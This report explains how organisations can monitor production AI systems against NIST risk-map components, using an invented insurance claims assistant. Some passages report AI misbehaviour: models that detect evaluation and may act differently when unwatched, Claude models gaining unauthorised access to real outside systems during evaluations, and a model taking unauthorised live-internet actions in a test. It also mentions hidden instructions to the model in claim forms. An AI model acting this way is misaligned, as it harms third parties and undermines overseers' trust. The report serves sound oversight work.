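# Monitoring AI systems in production against the components identified in risk mapping

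## The monitoring requirement and the terms it uses

Monitoring an AI system in production means measuring what it does once an organisation has put it to use. Software teams have long monitored live services for crashes and delays. They have more to monitor in an AI system, because it can run without either problem and still give wrong answers or do something nobody asked it to do. Organisations that manage such risks formally begin before release with a risk map, which records what the system is for, which parts it consists of, and what harm could follow if a part fails or changes. Monitoring against the map means checking, while the system is in use, whether those parts still do what the organisation expected.

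The monitoring requirement appears in two documents. The AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, published the same year, is an international standard for AI management systems, and an outside body can certify an organisation against it. Annex A of the standard lists controls, including A.6.2.6 on operation and monitoring, and Annex B gives guidance on carrying them out.

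Tests before release are not enough on their own. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests mostly run in controlled settings, that an AI system may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and that real users vary in ways no test reproduces. They also cite findings that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that those models act differently when they are not.

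In an invented example, an insurer uses an AI assistant to handle household claims. A supplier's language model reads each claim under a standing prompt, looks up the customer's policy in a document store, and drafts a decision letter with a payment amount. A filter removes other customers' personal data from the draft. A human claims handler approves the letter, and a software tool then sends the payment.

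### The framework and its revision

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the framework, divides risk management into four functions. GOVERN covers policies, roles and culture, and applies across the other three. In MAP, an organisation records a system's context, components, risks and possible impacts, and makes an initial decision on whether to go ahead. In MEASURE, it tests the system and tracks the mapped risks, and in MANAGE, it acts on the results. NIST divides each function into categories and numbered subcategories, and states that these are neither a checklist nor necessarily a sequence. Organisations may adopt all of them or only some.

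On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft successor to the framework, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, and asked for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's current label for its AI work, as in NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that it revised in September 2026. Version 1.0 remains the published text while the draft is under comment.

### The wording of MEASURE 2.4

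The monitoring item is MEASURE 2.4, one of thirteen on evaluating AI systems for trustworthy characteristics. NIST asks organisations to monitor "the functionality and behavior of the AI system and its components ..." when the system is in production.

The phrase between the dashes may qualify only the components, in which case MAP provides an inventory and the organisation monitors whatever the listed items do. Or it may qualify functionality and behaviour as well, in which case MAP must also contain a statement of how the system should function and behave, and monitoring means comparing the system with that statement.

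Suppose the insurer's assistant begins to tell claimants that a complaint would delay their payment. The insurer's map lists the language model but does not list pressure on claimants as a possible behaviour. If the map supplies only the inventory of components, MEASURE 2.4 covers this conduct because a listed component produces it. If the map also fixes the behaviours to be monitored, the insurer could monitor every one of them, miss the pressure, and still satisfy MEASURE 2.4. The inventory reading is harder to apply, though, because "behaviour" covers everything a component does, and no team can measure everything. A list of mapped behaviours is finite, and each entry comes with an expectation that an outsider can check.

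NIST's usage elsewhere slightly favours reading "as identified in the MAP function" as covering functionality and behaviour as well as components. The phrase recurs in every item from MEASURE 2.6 to 2.12. In five of those seven (on security and resilience, transparency and accountability, privacy, fairness, and environmental impact), it follows the whole subject of the sentence, as though MAP had identified the subject matter itself. In MEASURE 2.9, on explaining a model and interpreting its output, it attaches to the nearest noun, "context". MAP itself does little to settle the question. Organisations following it map risks for all components, including third-party software and data, and document the benefits of the intended functionality. But no MAP item explicitly includes a record of expected behaviour, so an organisation that takes the phrase to cover behaviour has to add one.

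The guidance is voluntary, so each organisation can choose how to apply it. The safer course is to take the inventory from the map, compare mapped functions and behaviours with what the mapping led people to expect, and reserve some effort for behaviour that nobody mapped. The last step matters because NIST tells users to keep applying MAP as a system's context, capabilities and risks change, and they can hardly do that if they monitor only what they have already mapped.

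More detail comes from the Playbook, an online companion in which NIST suggests actions for each item. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook page for this function, lists seven under MEASURE 2.4:

- Record how metrics in production differ from the same metrics in pre-release testing.
- Use statistical tests or expert judgement to measure how far new inputs and outputs have moved away from those in the test environment.
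- Look for anomalies, for instance with control limits, which are bounds on the variation a team regards as normal.
- Verify that alerts are in place for shifts in the data and for anomalies.
- Score outputs against ground truth, meaning the correct answers or real outcomes, as these become available.
- Have people review how the system handles unexpected data, warn users when outputs may be unreliable, and check that the reviewers have clear duties and training.
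- Collect cases from real use for later testing and monitoring, within the rules on consent and research ethics.

Most of these actions involve comparing the whole system's inputs and outputs in production with those from testing. The MEASURE 2.4 entry mentions components only in a question for the organisation's documentation, about how far each component's output suits the operational context. NIST also suggests monitoring reused components, third-party tools and models developed for another purpose, but this suggestion is under MEASURE 1.1, which covers choosing metrics. A team working only from the MEASURE 2.4 entry would miss it.

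The omission matters because one component can hide a change in another. Say the insurer sends 10,000 letters a month, and the language model puts another customer's details into one draft in a thousand. The filter catches 99% of these, so it removes details from about ten drafts a month, and a leak reaches a customer roughly once in ten months. Then the supplier updates the model, and the rate of faulty drafts rises to one in fifty. The filter now removes details from about 200 drafts a month and misses about two. Two letters in 10,000 are too few to show up when overall outputs are compared with the test baseline. But the filter's removals have risen twentyfold, so if the insurer had counted them, it would have seen the change within days. It would also have seen that it now relied heavily on a filter it had meant as a backstop.

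### Production, monitoring, functionality and behaviour

The Playbook entry does not define the main words of MEASURE 2.4. Rao and colleagues define two of them. They use "post-deployment" to mean the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation in production or application", so production can begin well before a general launch. If the insurer lets five handlers use the assistant on real claims for a month, that month counts as production. A silent trial, in which the assistant drafts letters that nobody reads or sends, probably does not, because the system is not yet doing any of the work.

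The same report defines monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or otherwise, and gives tracking, evaluation and data collection as examples. This definition is loose enough that a quarterly review of 200 closed claims satisfies it as well as a live dashboard does. The word "monitored" in MEASURE 2.4 therefore sets no frequency, and the Playbook adds only that monitoring should be regular. An organisation has to set the interval itself, unless another rule does. For US federal agencies, the report refers to continuous-monitoring requirements in M-25-21, a White House budget office memorandum. The report covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and leaves out such things as adoption rates and economic trends.

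Functionality is whether the system still performs its intended task to the required standard. Behaviour is what the system does in use, including conduct that no task metric measures. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar distinction when it defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what the system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. The primer calls for monitoring that catches mistakes, unsanctioned strategies and attempts at unauthorised actions.

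The insurer's assistant could calculate every payment correctly and still open the files of customers who have made no claim. Its accuracy score would not change. To find the problem, someone would have to read the log of files the assistant opened and know which ones it had reason to open. Functionality can usually be scored against a standard, but monitoring behaviour more often requires recording the system's actions and judging them, which is slower and harder to automate. The two overlap when, for example, a letter misstates the terms of a policy, which is both a failure at the task and conduct towards a customer.

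### The six categories in NIST AI 800-4

Rao and colleagues wrote their report at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and NIST published it in March 2026. The center held three workshops in April and May 2025, two with outside experts and federal agencies and a larger one with the NIST AI Consortium. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. For a parallel literature review, the staff drafted a set of categories from 23 papers that either described monitoring in real use or advanced its methods, then followed citations and attendees' suggestions until they had 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop quotations into categories and challenges, and the staff sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

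The result is six categories of monitoring. The examples in the right-hand column belong to the invented insurer.

| Category | What people measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Share of draft payments that match a handler's own calculation |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Failed look-ups in the document store |
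| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including output quality and transparency | How often handlers approve a draft without opening the claim |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Claim forms that contain hidden instructions to the model |
| Compliance | Whether components adhere to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether refusal letters state the right to appeal |
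| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide downstream effects | Whether refusals fall more heavily on poorer districts |

The survey by Rao and colleagues shows where practitioners and researchers see difficulty, but it does not test whether any monitoring method works. Operational and compliance monitoring took up a smaller share of both the workshop quotations and the literature. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers, while security made up a larger share of the papers. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors, but the numbers could also reflect who came to the workshops.

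The NIST report has no separate category for behaviour. It places deceptive behaviour under security and discusses sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter or agree with its user, under human factors. It also acknowledges that the categories overlap. An organisation that copies the six categories into its monitoring plan therefore has to decide where unwanted behaviour belongs, or no one may monitor for it. The categories also don't correspond to the parts of a system. The insurer's language model and its claims handler could each give rise to an entry in every row of the table. A monitoring plan needs to be organised both by component, like a risk map, and by purpose, like the NIST report.

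### Testing, observability, incident reporting and audit

Pre-release testing is the closest of several established activities that resemble production monitoring and share its data. It measures each metric before release, providing the baseline needed to judge whether a production figure is unusual. In the Playbook, NIST warns that tests on prepared data can only predict effects from an approximation of expected use. Monitoring shows what happened, but the insurer has less control over the conditions. It cannot choose which claims arrive in a given week, and for many of them it will not learn the right answer until months later, if ever.

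Software observability is the practice of inferring the state of a running program from its logs, traces and performance figures. Rao and colleagues trace automated checks of this kind from DevOps, a way of joining software development and operations that was taking shape by 2008, to MLOps, its counterpart for machine learning. They judge that these tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems require. At the insurer, for example, a letter written in good English within two seconds registers as a successful request even if it refuses a valid claim. Much of the other monitoring still depends on observability data, since a team that did not log the filter's removals cannot count them afterwards.

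Incident reporting means telling a regulator, a supplier or the people affected about something that has already gone wrong and been noticed, or recording it in a shared database. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants that May, describes incidents as including attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST lists monitoring and evidence collection as one area for future work and the sharing of incident information as another. Monitoring provides information for reports, and reports from elsewhere help an organisation decide what to monitor. But reporting is a poor substitute for measurement. One attendee at the 2025 workshops complained that current efforts depend on which incidents reach the news.

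An audit examines whether an organisation does what it has undertaken to do. It is usually periodic and done by someone independent of the team, and it covers the organisation as much as the system. An auditor at the insurer would ask whether somebody reviews the filter count each week, who that is, and what happened the last time it rose. Monitoring records are evidence for the audit, and the audit is one of the few checks on the monitoring. Such a check is needed, and another workshop attendee asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures.

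### When a test reaches real systems

Events in 2026 made "in production", which looks like the easiest term in MEASURE 2.4, harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. As is usual in such evaluations, they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that accompany the released models.

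Under the NIST definition, these systems were not in production, because nobody had put them to work. The exercise was run for measurement, with safeguards off, in a configuration that Anthropic does not offer to customers. MEASURE 2.4 would not have applied, and there would have been no production behaviour to compare with pre-release tests, which is its usual method. This classification made no difference to the organisations whose systems the models entered, because the models were acting on real computers, as they would have in production, and with fewer protections.

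"Production" describes what an organisation intends, but the harm depended on what the system could reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a related test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Unlike in the misconfigured tests, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. If intention is the criterion, none of these tests were production, because nobody was using the model for its ordinary work. If reach is the criterion, all of them called for the kind of monitoring a live system gets.

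According to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, OpenAI first disclosed incidents involving its own models on 21 July. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its evaluation transcripts two days later. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic found that set in August, while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude itself reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

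A retrospective search on that scale is measurement. It gives some assurance that the count of four is close to complete, although if the first pass missed the signs of access in a transcript, the second pass would not have included it. The search did not help the people affected in January, who could not have heard from Anthropic before the summer because nobody looked for the evidence until it had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months.

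US agencies have since addressed the gap with separate guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sets out ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating highly capable agents (AI systems that act on their own to pursue a goal). The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity and validating the monitors. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but the agencies say they may also apply to deployers.

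Few organisations run evaluations of that kind, but many test a new version of a system in an environment that resembles the live one. The insurer would test an updated language model on old claims before using it on new ones. If the payment tool in that environment is still connected to the real bank account, a test can pay out real money while every production metric remains normal. The connection between the test environment and the payment system therefore belongs in the risk map, with a check that it is disabled before each test and an alert if a payment goes out during one.

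## Turning the risk map into a list of things to monitor

To monitor an AI system against its risk map, an organisation has to decide what to count, what figure to expect, and who acts when the actual figure is too far from it. A monitoring register is a table of these decisions. Each row links one mapped risk and one component to a signal, a metric, a baseline, a threshold, an owner and a response. Many organisations already keep a risk register, which lists risks and their treatment. The monitoring register adds a way to notice when a listed risk is growing. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, describes how risk registers can feed into a risk profile of the whole enterprise.

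### What counts as a component

A component is a part whose failure or change can alter what the system does. That definition covers nearly everything, including the electricity supply, so a team needs a narrower rule. One workable rule is to count a part only if a change in it could alter an outcome listed in the map. Suppose the insurer's map lists wrong payments, wrong refusals and disclosures of personal data. The team can leave out the archive of sent letters, because losing it would cause none of these. If the map also lists failure to produce records for a regulator, the archive becomes a component, so two insurers with identical software can have different lists.

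Published inventories are a useful start. A software bill of materials is a structured list of a program's components, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has set out what one should contain for an AI system: models, databases, software tools, the data flows between them, and hardware. But the group wrote its list to help secure the supply chain, and it omits some parts that matter for monitoring. Five parts of the insurer's system are hard to classify.

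The standing prompt, often called a system prompt, is a few paragraphs that someone with access can edit in a minute. The G7 list has no entry for it, but the prompt easily passes the test, because if someone deletes the sentence telling the model to mention the right to appeal, refusal letters may stop mentioning it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that test results apply only to the exact configuration tested. They advise documenting every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. The prompt therefore needs a version number and an owner.

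Teams can easily overlook the retrieval index, the searchable copy of the policy documents, because the documents are already on the list. But if nobody rebuilt the index after the documents' wording last changed, it will be out of date even if they are correct.

The filter is both a component and a control, meaning a measure the insurer has taken against a risk. The G7 group lists input and output filters under security controls. A team that thinks of the filter only as a control may rely on it without checking that it still works. The filter passes the test because a broken one lets personal data through.

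The hardware that runs the model belongs on the monitoring list if the risk map includes late decisions, since an overloaded server delays letters. Changing the processor can also alter the rounding in the model's arithmetic, which occasionally changes the words it produces. An insurer that runs its own model should list the hardware. An insurer that buys access to a model cannot inspect the hardware, so it would list the supplier's service and measure response times and errors.

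The claims handler is the hardest case, because calling a person a component sounds odd and the G7 list has no entry for human reviewers. Yet if handlers approve letters without reading them, incorrect drafts reach customers. NIST's crosswalk between the AI RMF and a final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 links MAP 2.1, on the system's tasks and methods, to guidance on human resources as well as on data, tools and computing. It is best to treat the whole review step as the component, including the screen, the instructions and the time allowed for each letter. Otherwise the insurer may blame individuals for failures that their workload causes.

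A team also has to decide how finely to divide the system. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) describes software components as containing subcomponents, which may contain further ones. Monitoring every level would be impractical. Splitting a component makes sense when its parts change on different schedules or have different owners. For example, the insurer's product team writes the policy documents, while its IT team maintains the index.

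### What MAP supplies

The AI RMF treats the results of MAP as the basis for MEASURE. Seven MAP items supply most of what the register needs.

MAP 1.1 covers the intended purpose, the users, the setting and the assumptions behind the design. Any of these assumptions can stop being true, so each is a candidate for monitoring. The insurer assumes that every claim concerns a policy it wrote itself. If the insurer takes over another company's customers, that assumption becomes false even though no component has changed.

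MAP 2.2 adds the limits of the system's knowledge and the ways people may use and oversee its output. NIST's *Map*, the Playbook page for this function, suggests documenting conditions outside the intended use and dependencies on upstream data. The insurer might record that its assistant cannot judge photographs of damage, then count the claims that arrive with photographs and check that a handler looked at them.

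An organisation maps the risks of its components under MAP 4.1 and records its internal controls for them under MAP 4.2. NIST suggests keeping an inventory of third-party material, from hardware to foundation models, and reviewing suppliers' release schedules. The insurer can use these schedules to plan extra checks around a model update. NIST also suggests treating a supplier's obstruction of risk mapping as a sign of increased risk, which matters because a deployer often has limited access to a supplier's components.

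MAP 3.5 covers human oversight. NIST suggests evaluating whether oversight practices are valid and reliable, and retesting them after extensive changes. The insurer should therefore measure how well its handlers catch errors before release, just as it measures the model's accuracy.

The figures come from the other two items. Under MAP 5.1, the organisation estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact from evidence such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. Under MAP 1.5, it sets its risk tolerance. NIST suggests setting a maximum level of risk above which the organisation will not deploy the system, or will retire it early. NIST also accepts qualitative scales for impact, such as red, amber and green. A colour is enough to decide what to examine first, but it is hard to turn into a threshold. If the insurer has rated its privacy risk amber, someone still has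 to decide how many disclosures a year that allows.

### From one mapped risk to one row

MAP identifies the impacts and the parts, but a register also needs to show how a fault in a part would lead to an impact. Engineers can work this out with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an established engineering method. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes FMEA as a bottom-up analysis in which engineers consider how each component could fail and predict the effects.

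Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI systems. They list typical causes, detection signals and controls for each of twelve failure modes. When a tool fails, for instance, the cause may be a time-out or a changed interface. The signals are a jump in tool errors and longer sequences of actions, and the controls include health monitoring and automatic cut-offs. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists fifteen failure modes, grouped into reasoning failures, input and context failures, and system and operational failures.

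Such lists help a team think of failures it might have missed, but they are generic, and they fill only part of a row. The team still has to find the baseline, threshold and owner from its own tests and its own map. One of the insurer's mapped risks is that a letter discloses another customer's personal data. The team can turn it into a row as follows:

1. It writes a failure hypothesis specific enough to test. "The filter may fail" is too vague. A better version is that the filter misses personal details in a format it was not built for, such as a new style of policy number.
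2. It names the component, which here is the filter.
3. It looks for an observable signal. The filter's log contains only what the filter removed, and a fall in removals could mean a better model or a worse filter. So the team puts fictitious customer details into 2,000 test drafts a week and records which ones the filter catches.
4. It defines the metric as the share of planted details that the filter catches.
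5. It takes the baseline from tests before release, in which the filter caught 99%, or all but about 20 in 2,000.
6. It sets the threshold at 98.5%, or 30 misses.
7. It names an owner, the data protection manager, who has the authority to stop letters going out.
8. It writes down the response. Staff check every letter for personal data until the filter passes again, and they search the letters sent since the last good test.

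The insurer sets the threshold based on its risk tolerance. Suppose it accepts an average of one disclosure every three months, or 0.33 a month. The expected number of disclosures is the number of letters, times the share of drafts that contain another customer's details, times the share of those details that the filter misses. At baseline this is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.1 a month. If the share of faulty drafts doubles and the filter's miss rate rises to 1.5%, this rises to 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.015, or 0.3 a month, just inside the tolerance. The insurer therefore needs a second threshold, in a row for the language model, at two removals per 1,000 drafts. It also needs statistical methods to tell whether a rise from 20 misses to 30 is a real change or chance.

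Using a share or a rate instead of a raw count can reverse a conclusion. Pan and colleagues analysed reports from California road tests of self-driving cars between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo recorded 224 disengagements, meaning exits from autonomous mode, and Zoox recorded 58. But Waymo's cars had driven much further, and Zoox's rate of 0.593 per 1,000 miles was about seven times Waymo's rate of 0.083. The insurer would make a similar mistake if it counted wrong letters after a storm without dividing by the number of letters sent.

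### Five rows for the claims assistant

The table gives one row for each main component, with invented figures. The "excess" is the part of a loss that the customer bears.

| Component | Mapped risk and failure hypothesis | Signal | Metric | Baseline | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Wrong payment: after an update, the model forgets to deduct the excess | Handlers' own calculations for 300 random claims a week, made before they see the draft | Share of drafts wrong by more than £10 | 2% | 4% | Claims quality manager | Handlers calculate every payment; return to the previous model if the supplier still offers it |
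| Retrieval index | Decision based on the wrong terms: the index still holds an old edition after a policy changes | Edition number of each retrieved document, compared with the policy database | Share of look-ups that return the latest edition | 99.8% | Below 99.5% on any day | Document systems manager | Hold affected letters, rebuild the index, recheck letters already sent |
| Filter | Disclosure of personal data: the filter misses details in a new format | Results for 2,000 test drafts a week with planted details | Share of planted details caught | 99% | Below 98.5% | Data protection manager | Staff check every letter; search letters sent since the last good test |
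| Payment tool | Unauthorised payment: the tool pays twice after a time-out | Daily match of bank payments with approvals | Payments without an approval of their own | 0 | 1 | Finance controller | Suspend the tool, pay by hand, recover the money |
| Claims handler | Wrong letter sent: under time pressure, handlers approve drafts without checking them | Log of whether the handler opened the claim file before approving | Share of approvals with the file unopened | 5% | 10% in any week | Operational risk manager | Reduce the daily quota; recheck a sample of that week's approvals |

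The insurer can learn more from some rows than from others. It can match every payment with an approval automatically, so it can act on a single mismatch. Checking the model's calculations takes a handler's time, so the insurer has to rely on a sample.

The handler row has the weakest signal, because a handler can open a file without reading it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests other signals for hospitals, including clusters of cases in which clinicians override the AI, the time they take to process its output, and reports of near misses. These are ambiguous too, because if handlers correct fewer drafts, the drafts may have improved or the handlers may have stopped checking them. The insurer could resolve this as it did for the filter, by planting a few wrong drafts and intercepting any that a handler approves. It would need to tell staff about the practice and use it sparingly. The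 row's owner sits outside the claims department because a manager with a target for speed has a reason to tolerate quick approvals.

### Why sound components can fail together

A pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen on 28 May. The policy renews on 1 June with a higher excess, and the claim arrives on 3 June. The terms in force on 28 May apply, but the index returns the latest edition, as the insurer designed it to. The model calculates the payment correctly from that edition, and the filter finds nobody else's data. The handler opens the file, compares the letter with the policy on the screen, and sees that they agree. The tool pays the approved amount once. The insurer has underpaid the customer, but no metric in the table shows a fault. A handler who had calculated the payment independently would have used the same edition.

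The error arose between the components, because the index supplied the current terms and the calculation needed the terms that applied on the date of the damage. Pan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. They observe that this can happen without any single component appearing to have failed.

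Such propagation also makes layers of checking look safer than they are. If 2% of drafts are wrong and handlers miss one wrong draft in ten, multiplying the two rates gives 20 wrong letters in 10,000. This assumes that handlers are equally likely to catch every kind of error. But suppose 50 of the 200 wrong drafts rest on the wrong policy edition, and handlers miss all 50 because they see the same edition on their screens. If they still miss one in ten of the other 150, another 15 get through and 65 wrong letters go out. The filter threshold depends on a similar assumption, that the filter misses the same share of personal details whatever put them into the draft.

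Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently. In a simulation they describe, researchers injected errors into the modules a self-driving car uses to detect objects and locate itself. A statistical model in which one module's errors raised another's error rate fitted the results better than models that treated the modules separately. They also cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A second copy of the insurer's language model would therefore be a weak check on the first.

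To catch such failures, the insurer needs an end-to-end metric, which compares the final outcome with the correct one. Each month, an assessor could recalculate the payments for 200 closed claims from the signed contracts and the original evidence, without seeing the assistant's drafts or the documents it retrieved.

Even a random sample of claims can miss the renewal problem. If customers claim a week after the damage on average, and policies renew once a year, about 2% of claims, or 200 of the 10,000 each month, are made after a renewal for damage that happened before it. If the change in terms affects the payment in a quarter of these, 50 letters a month are wrong. A random sample of 200 claims would contain one such letter on average, and more than a third of samples would contain none. But if the insurer sampled only claims with a renewal between the damage and the claim, about one letter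 in four would be wrong. The insurer gains more from working out where components depend on each other than from enlarging the random sample.

End-to-end metrics do not replace component metrics. They are usually slower, because someone has to determine the correct outcome, and they do not show which part to repair. They can also stay steady while one component compensates for another, as the filter did after the model update.

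### Analysing the system as a whole

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a safety-engineering method for finding hazards that arise from interactions. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems trained by reinforcement learning, explains that STPA treats accidents as failures to keep a system under adequate control rather than as chains of component failures. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives, and look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Finally, they work out why those actions might occur and derive requirements to prevent them.

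At the insurer, one loss is a payment that nobody authorised. The handler controls the payment tool by approving drafts, so the analysts ask when an approval could be unsafe. One case is a draft that has changed since the handler read it. For example, a customer sends a late repair bill, the model redrafts the letter with a higher amount, and the handler approves it from a screen that has not refreshed. The approval is genuine and the tool pays exactly once, so the payment row in the table would not show the problem. The tool must therefore pay only the version and amount that the handler saw. The insurer can enforce this requirement in software and monitor it by counting payments that differ from the version on the handler's screen.

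In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) apply STPA to an AI agent that resolves calendar clashes. They begin with the people affected, ask what each values, and turn each value into a possible loss. In their example, a user's medical appointment clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, but the email reveals what the appointment is for. Looking up the calendar and sending an email are each harmless, but passing private details from one to the other causes harm.

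The study turned its requirements into exact rules on data and tool calls, for example that no email may contain details private to anyone other than its recipient. It then built a formal model of the agent's tools and searched the possible sequences of actions up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. The test covered a model of a simple agent rather than one in use, and the guarantee depends on someone having labelled private data correctly. An organisation that adopts such rules still has to monitor whether the labels are accurate, whether the rules remain switched on, and how often they block an action.

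STPA also helps a team choose earlier signals. *E-LENS* (2025) explains that the method separates loss states, which stakeholders find unacceptable, from hazard states, in which no loss has yet occurred but one could follow. Losses can include unfairness and damage to reputation as well as lost assets. A disclosure in a draft letter is a hazard, and it becomes a loss when the letter reaches a customer. The insurer sees far more drafts with disclosures than delivered letters with them, so counting the drafts gives it more data and an earlier warning.

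FMEA is the easier method to start with, because a team can work through its list of components one at a time and get at least one row in the register for each. STPA takes more effort, but it suits systems in which the model can act through tools. STPA identifies worst cases without ranking them by likelihood, so it can add many rows without showing which matter most.

### What to monitor first and what to leave unmeasured

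Every item on the monitoring list takes staff time, and people who get frequent false alarms learn to ignore real ones. Under MEASURE 1.1, NIST asks organisations to select metrics for the mapped risks, starting with the most significant. Pan and colleagues approximate the size of a risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity, and the estimates from MAP 5.1 provide both figures.

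Multiplying likelihood by severity gives a rough order of priority but hides differences that affect how to monitor. If the insurer gets 500 payments a month wrong by £20 each, the errors come to £10,000 a month. One wrong payment of £240,000 every two years averages the same amount. The small, frequent errors will appear in any reasonable weekly sample, but the single large one almost certainly will not, so the insurer has to check every payment above a certain size. Pan and colleagues note that failures in AI agents often follow this pattern, with many harmless ones and a few catastrophic ones.

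*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends more frequent, detailed and comprehensive monitoring for higher-risk systems. It also recommends deciding in advance the tolerable rates of false alarms and missed problems, and recalibrating thresholds regularly and after major changes. The insurer could match payments daily, test the filter weekly and recalculate closed claims monthly, then repeat all three checks whenever the supplier updates the model.

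The insurer could also make the system narrower. NIST points out that a chatbot with a fixed task and templated responses is easier to map and measure than an open-ended one. Doshi and colleagues similarly limit their method to agents with specific tasks, because it is difficult to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. Restricting the assistant to claims under £5,000 would remove the risk of a £240,000 error, which the insurer could otherwise only watch for.

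Some risks will still have no metric. Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations should document the risks that they "will not – or cannot" measure, and in the Playbook NIST suggests recording the justification and any metrics they considered and rejected. The two kinds of risk need different treatment. If the insurer decides not to count minor spelling mistakes because they do little harm, someone with authority over the risk tolerance should approve that decision.

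Other risks leave nothing in the records to count. A claimant who receives a discouraging letter may give up a valid claim without complaining, and the file closes like any other. The harm could be large, and the insurer has no estimate of it. NIST asks organisations, under MEASURE 3.2, to consider how to track risks that have no metric yet. The insurer could telephone 50 people each quarter whose claims had lapsed and ask why they did not continue. Fifty answers would be too few to give a precise rate, but they could show whether the problem exists. Meanwhile, the risk should stay in the register with an empty metric column, a named owner and a review date, so that managers can see it is unmeasured even when the readings for all the other risks are normal.

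## Detecting when a system stops working as intended

A threshold is useful only if a team can tell a real change from chance. Even if the insurer's filter still catches 99% of the planted details, it will reach its limit of 30 misses by chance about one week in fifty. One such week is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but two in a row are strong evidence. The calculation is easy because the insurer knows at once which details the filter missed. For most of what an AI system does, the team learns the correct answer late or never, and the cases keep changing.

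### Drift, faults and new versions

Data drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs X that a system receives, or how common each kind of case is. If a wet winter brings the insurer more flood claims, P(X) changes but the right payment for any given claim does not. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the distribution of correct outputs Y for a given input. If a court rules that a standard clause covers damage it used to exclude, P(Y|X) changes even if customers send in the same kinds of claims.

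Unlike both kinds of drift, a software fault begins inside the system, but it can look exactly like data drift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. When listeners lose interest, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. Recorded activity also falls when the software fails to match listeners with their records and fills the gaps with zeros, but those listeners are no more likely to leave than before. A real loss of interest may require retraining the model, whereas a failed match requires repairing the data pipeline.

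A change to the model or its prompt alters the outputs while the inputs and the correct answers stay the same. A version log is the quickest way to find such a change, if someone recorded it. A team can also send the system the same few hundred test inputs every day, so that any lasting change in the outputs must come from the system.

| Cause | What changes | What a team can see without correct answers |
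|---|---|---|
| Data drift | How common each kind of input is | The change itself, but not whether it does harm |
| Concept drift | The correct output for a given input | Nothing, unless the inputs change as well |
| Software fault | What the system records, retrieves or returns | Often error messages, missing values or out-of-date records |
| New model or prompt | The system's output for a given input | Different outputs for the fixed test inputs |

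The blank in the concept drift row cannot be filled, because a team without correct answers has only the inputs and the system's outputs. If P(X) and the system both stay the same, the distribution of anything the team can calculate from those inputs and outputs also stays the same, even if the correct answers have changed. After the court ruling, the insurer's dashboards would look normal while the assistant refused claims that the insurer now had to pay. To detect the problem, somebody has to read the ruling or check decisions against the current law.

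### Measuring data drift

The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure of data drift. A team sorts cases into bands and compares each band's share in production, p, with its share in the baseline, q:

PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p/q)

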